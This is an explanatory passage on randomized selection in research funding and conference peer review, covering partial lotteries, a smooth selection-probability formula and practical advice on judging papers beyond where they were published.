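If committees can't tell which papers near the cutoff are better, they could openly choose among them at random. Research funders already do this. New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, and others, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, have followed. A typical scheme rejects the weakest applications, sometimes funds the strongest automatically, and draws lots among the rest. One reason funders give is that panels no longer spend hours arguing over applications of nearly equal quality.

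Goldberg and colleagues proved that a lottery can't raise the expected quality of what a funder chooses if the funder knows how reviews relate to quality. A lottery's expected quality is the average over the selections it might draw, and the best of those selections is at least as good as the average. The case for a lottery has to rest on something else, such as saving time, reducing bias or the lack of a reliable model of the reviews.

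Goldberg and colleagues develop that last argument with a method called MERIT, which gives each application a range of plausible quality. Suppose two applications have overlapping ranges and a funder can support only one. If it always picks the first, it might always pick the worse one, whereas a coin toss gives the better one a 50% chance, whichever it is. MERIT extends this idea to thousands of applications, setting each one's chance of being funded to get the best possible result in the worst case.

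In existing lotteries, a small change in one review can also greatly change an applicant's chance of winning. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight applications and two awards. The best application wins automatically, and the next two have an even chance of the other award. If one reviewer raises the score of the fourth-best application by a point, it joins the draw, and all three have a one-in-three chance. With real scores from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss foundation, changing one review by a point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

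Their remedy is to let the chance of selection rise steadily with the score:

$$p_i = \min\{1, \max\{0,\; w\,u_i + b\}\}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the application's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, $w$ sets how steeply the chance rises with the score, and $b$ is chosen so that the chances add up to the number of awards. With $w = 2$ and $b = -0.6$, an application scoring 0.4 has a 20% chance and one scoring 0.7 has an 80% chance. A smaller $w$ makes each review matter less but lets in more low-scoring applications.

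If conferences used a lottery, an individual acceptance would be weaker evidence of merit, unless the published record showed which papers had won a draw. The loss might be small, since the scores in the simulation of ICLR 2027 already did not distinguish between many papers at the cutoff.

In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) consider a voluntary lottery that would remove some papers at random before review. With fewer papers to read, reviewers could judge the rest more carefully. In their model, the lottery works best when the weaker papers enter and the stronger ones stay out. If reviewers gain too little from the lighter load, the benefit doesn't justify losing good papers. The lottery would also rely on authors recognizing that their paper is weak and accepting the risk that it will be removed.

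### What to check besides the venue

TMLR's main question, whether the evidence supports the claims, works for any paper. A reader can write down the paper's most important claim and find the theorem, table or experiment meant to establish it. If the abstract claims a general result but the paper shows it only on three datasets, the narrower claim may still be useful.

Missing information deserves particular attention because reviewers and AI checkers both struggle to notice it. For an experiment, a reader can check whether the paper reports the number of runs, the variation between them, and how much effort the researchers put into tuning competing methods compared with their own. If the code is available, a reader can learn more from running the smallest experiment than from another review.

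AI tools can help find errors in proofs, formulas and tables. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues used was cheap and usually right about the mistakes it reported, but it missed many planted errors, so a paper may contain errors even if the checker finds none. Looking up a few references takes minutes and can show whether the authors checked their own work.

For ICLR papers, the specific objections in the public reviews are more useful than the average score. A reader can check whether a reviewer found an error or merely thought the subject unimportant, and whether the current version fixes the problem.

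After a year or two, later work is usually better evidence of a paper's merit than the original review decision. It matters whether other groups have reproduced the result or built on it, and a citation count alone won't show that.

A hiring committee can ask candidates to choose their best two papers and explain them. The choice is informative because authors at ICML 2023 were good at predicting which of their own papers would get the most citations. Discussing the papers also tests whether candidates understand them, as Shah's interviews with TMLR authors did. Reading two papers from each of 20 shortlisted candidates would take a committee 80 hours in total, at two hours a paper.
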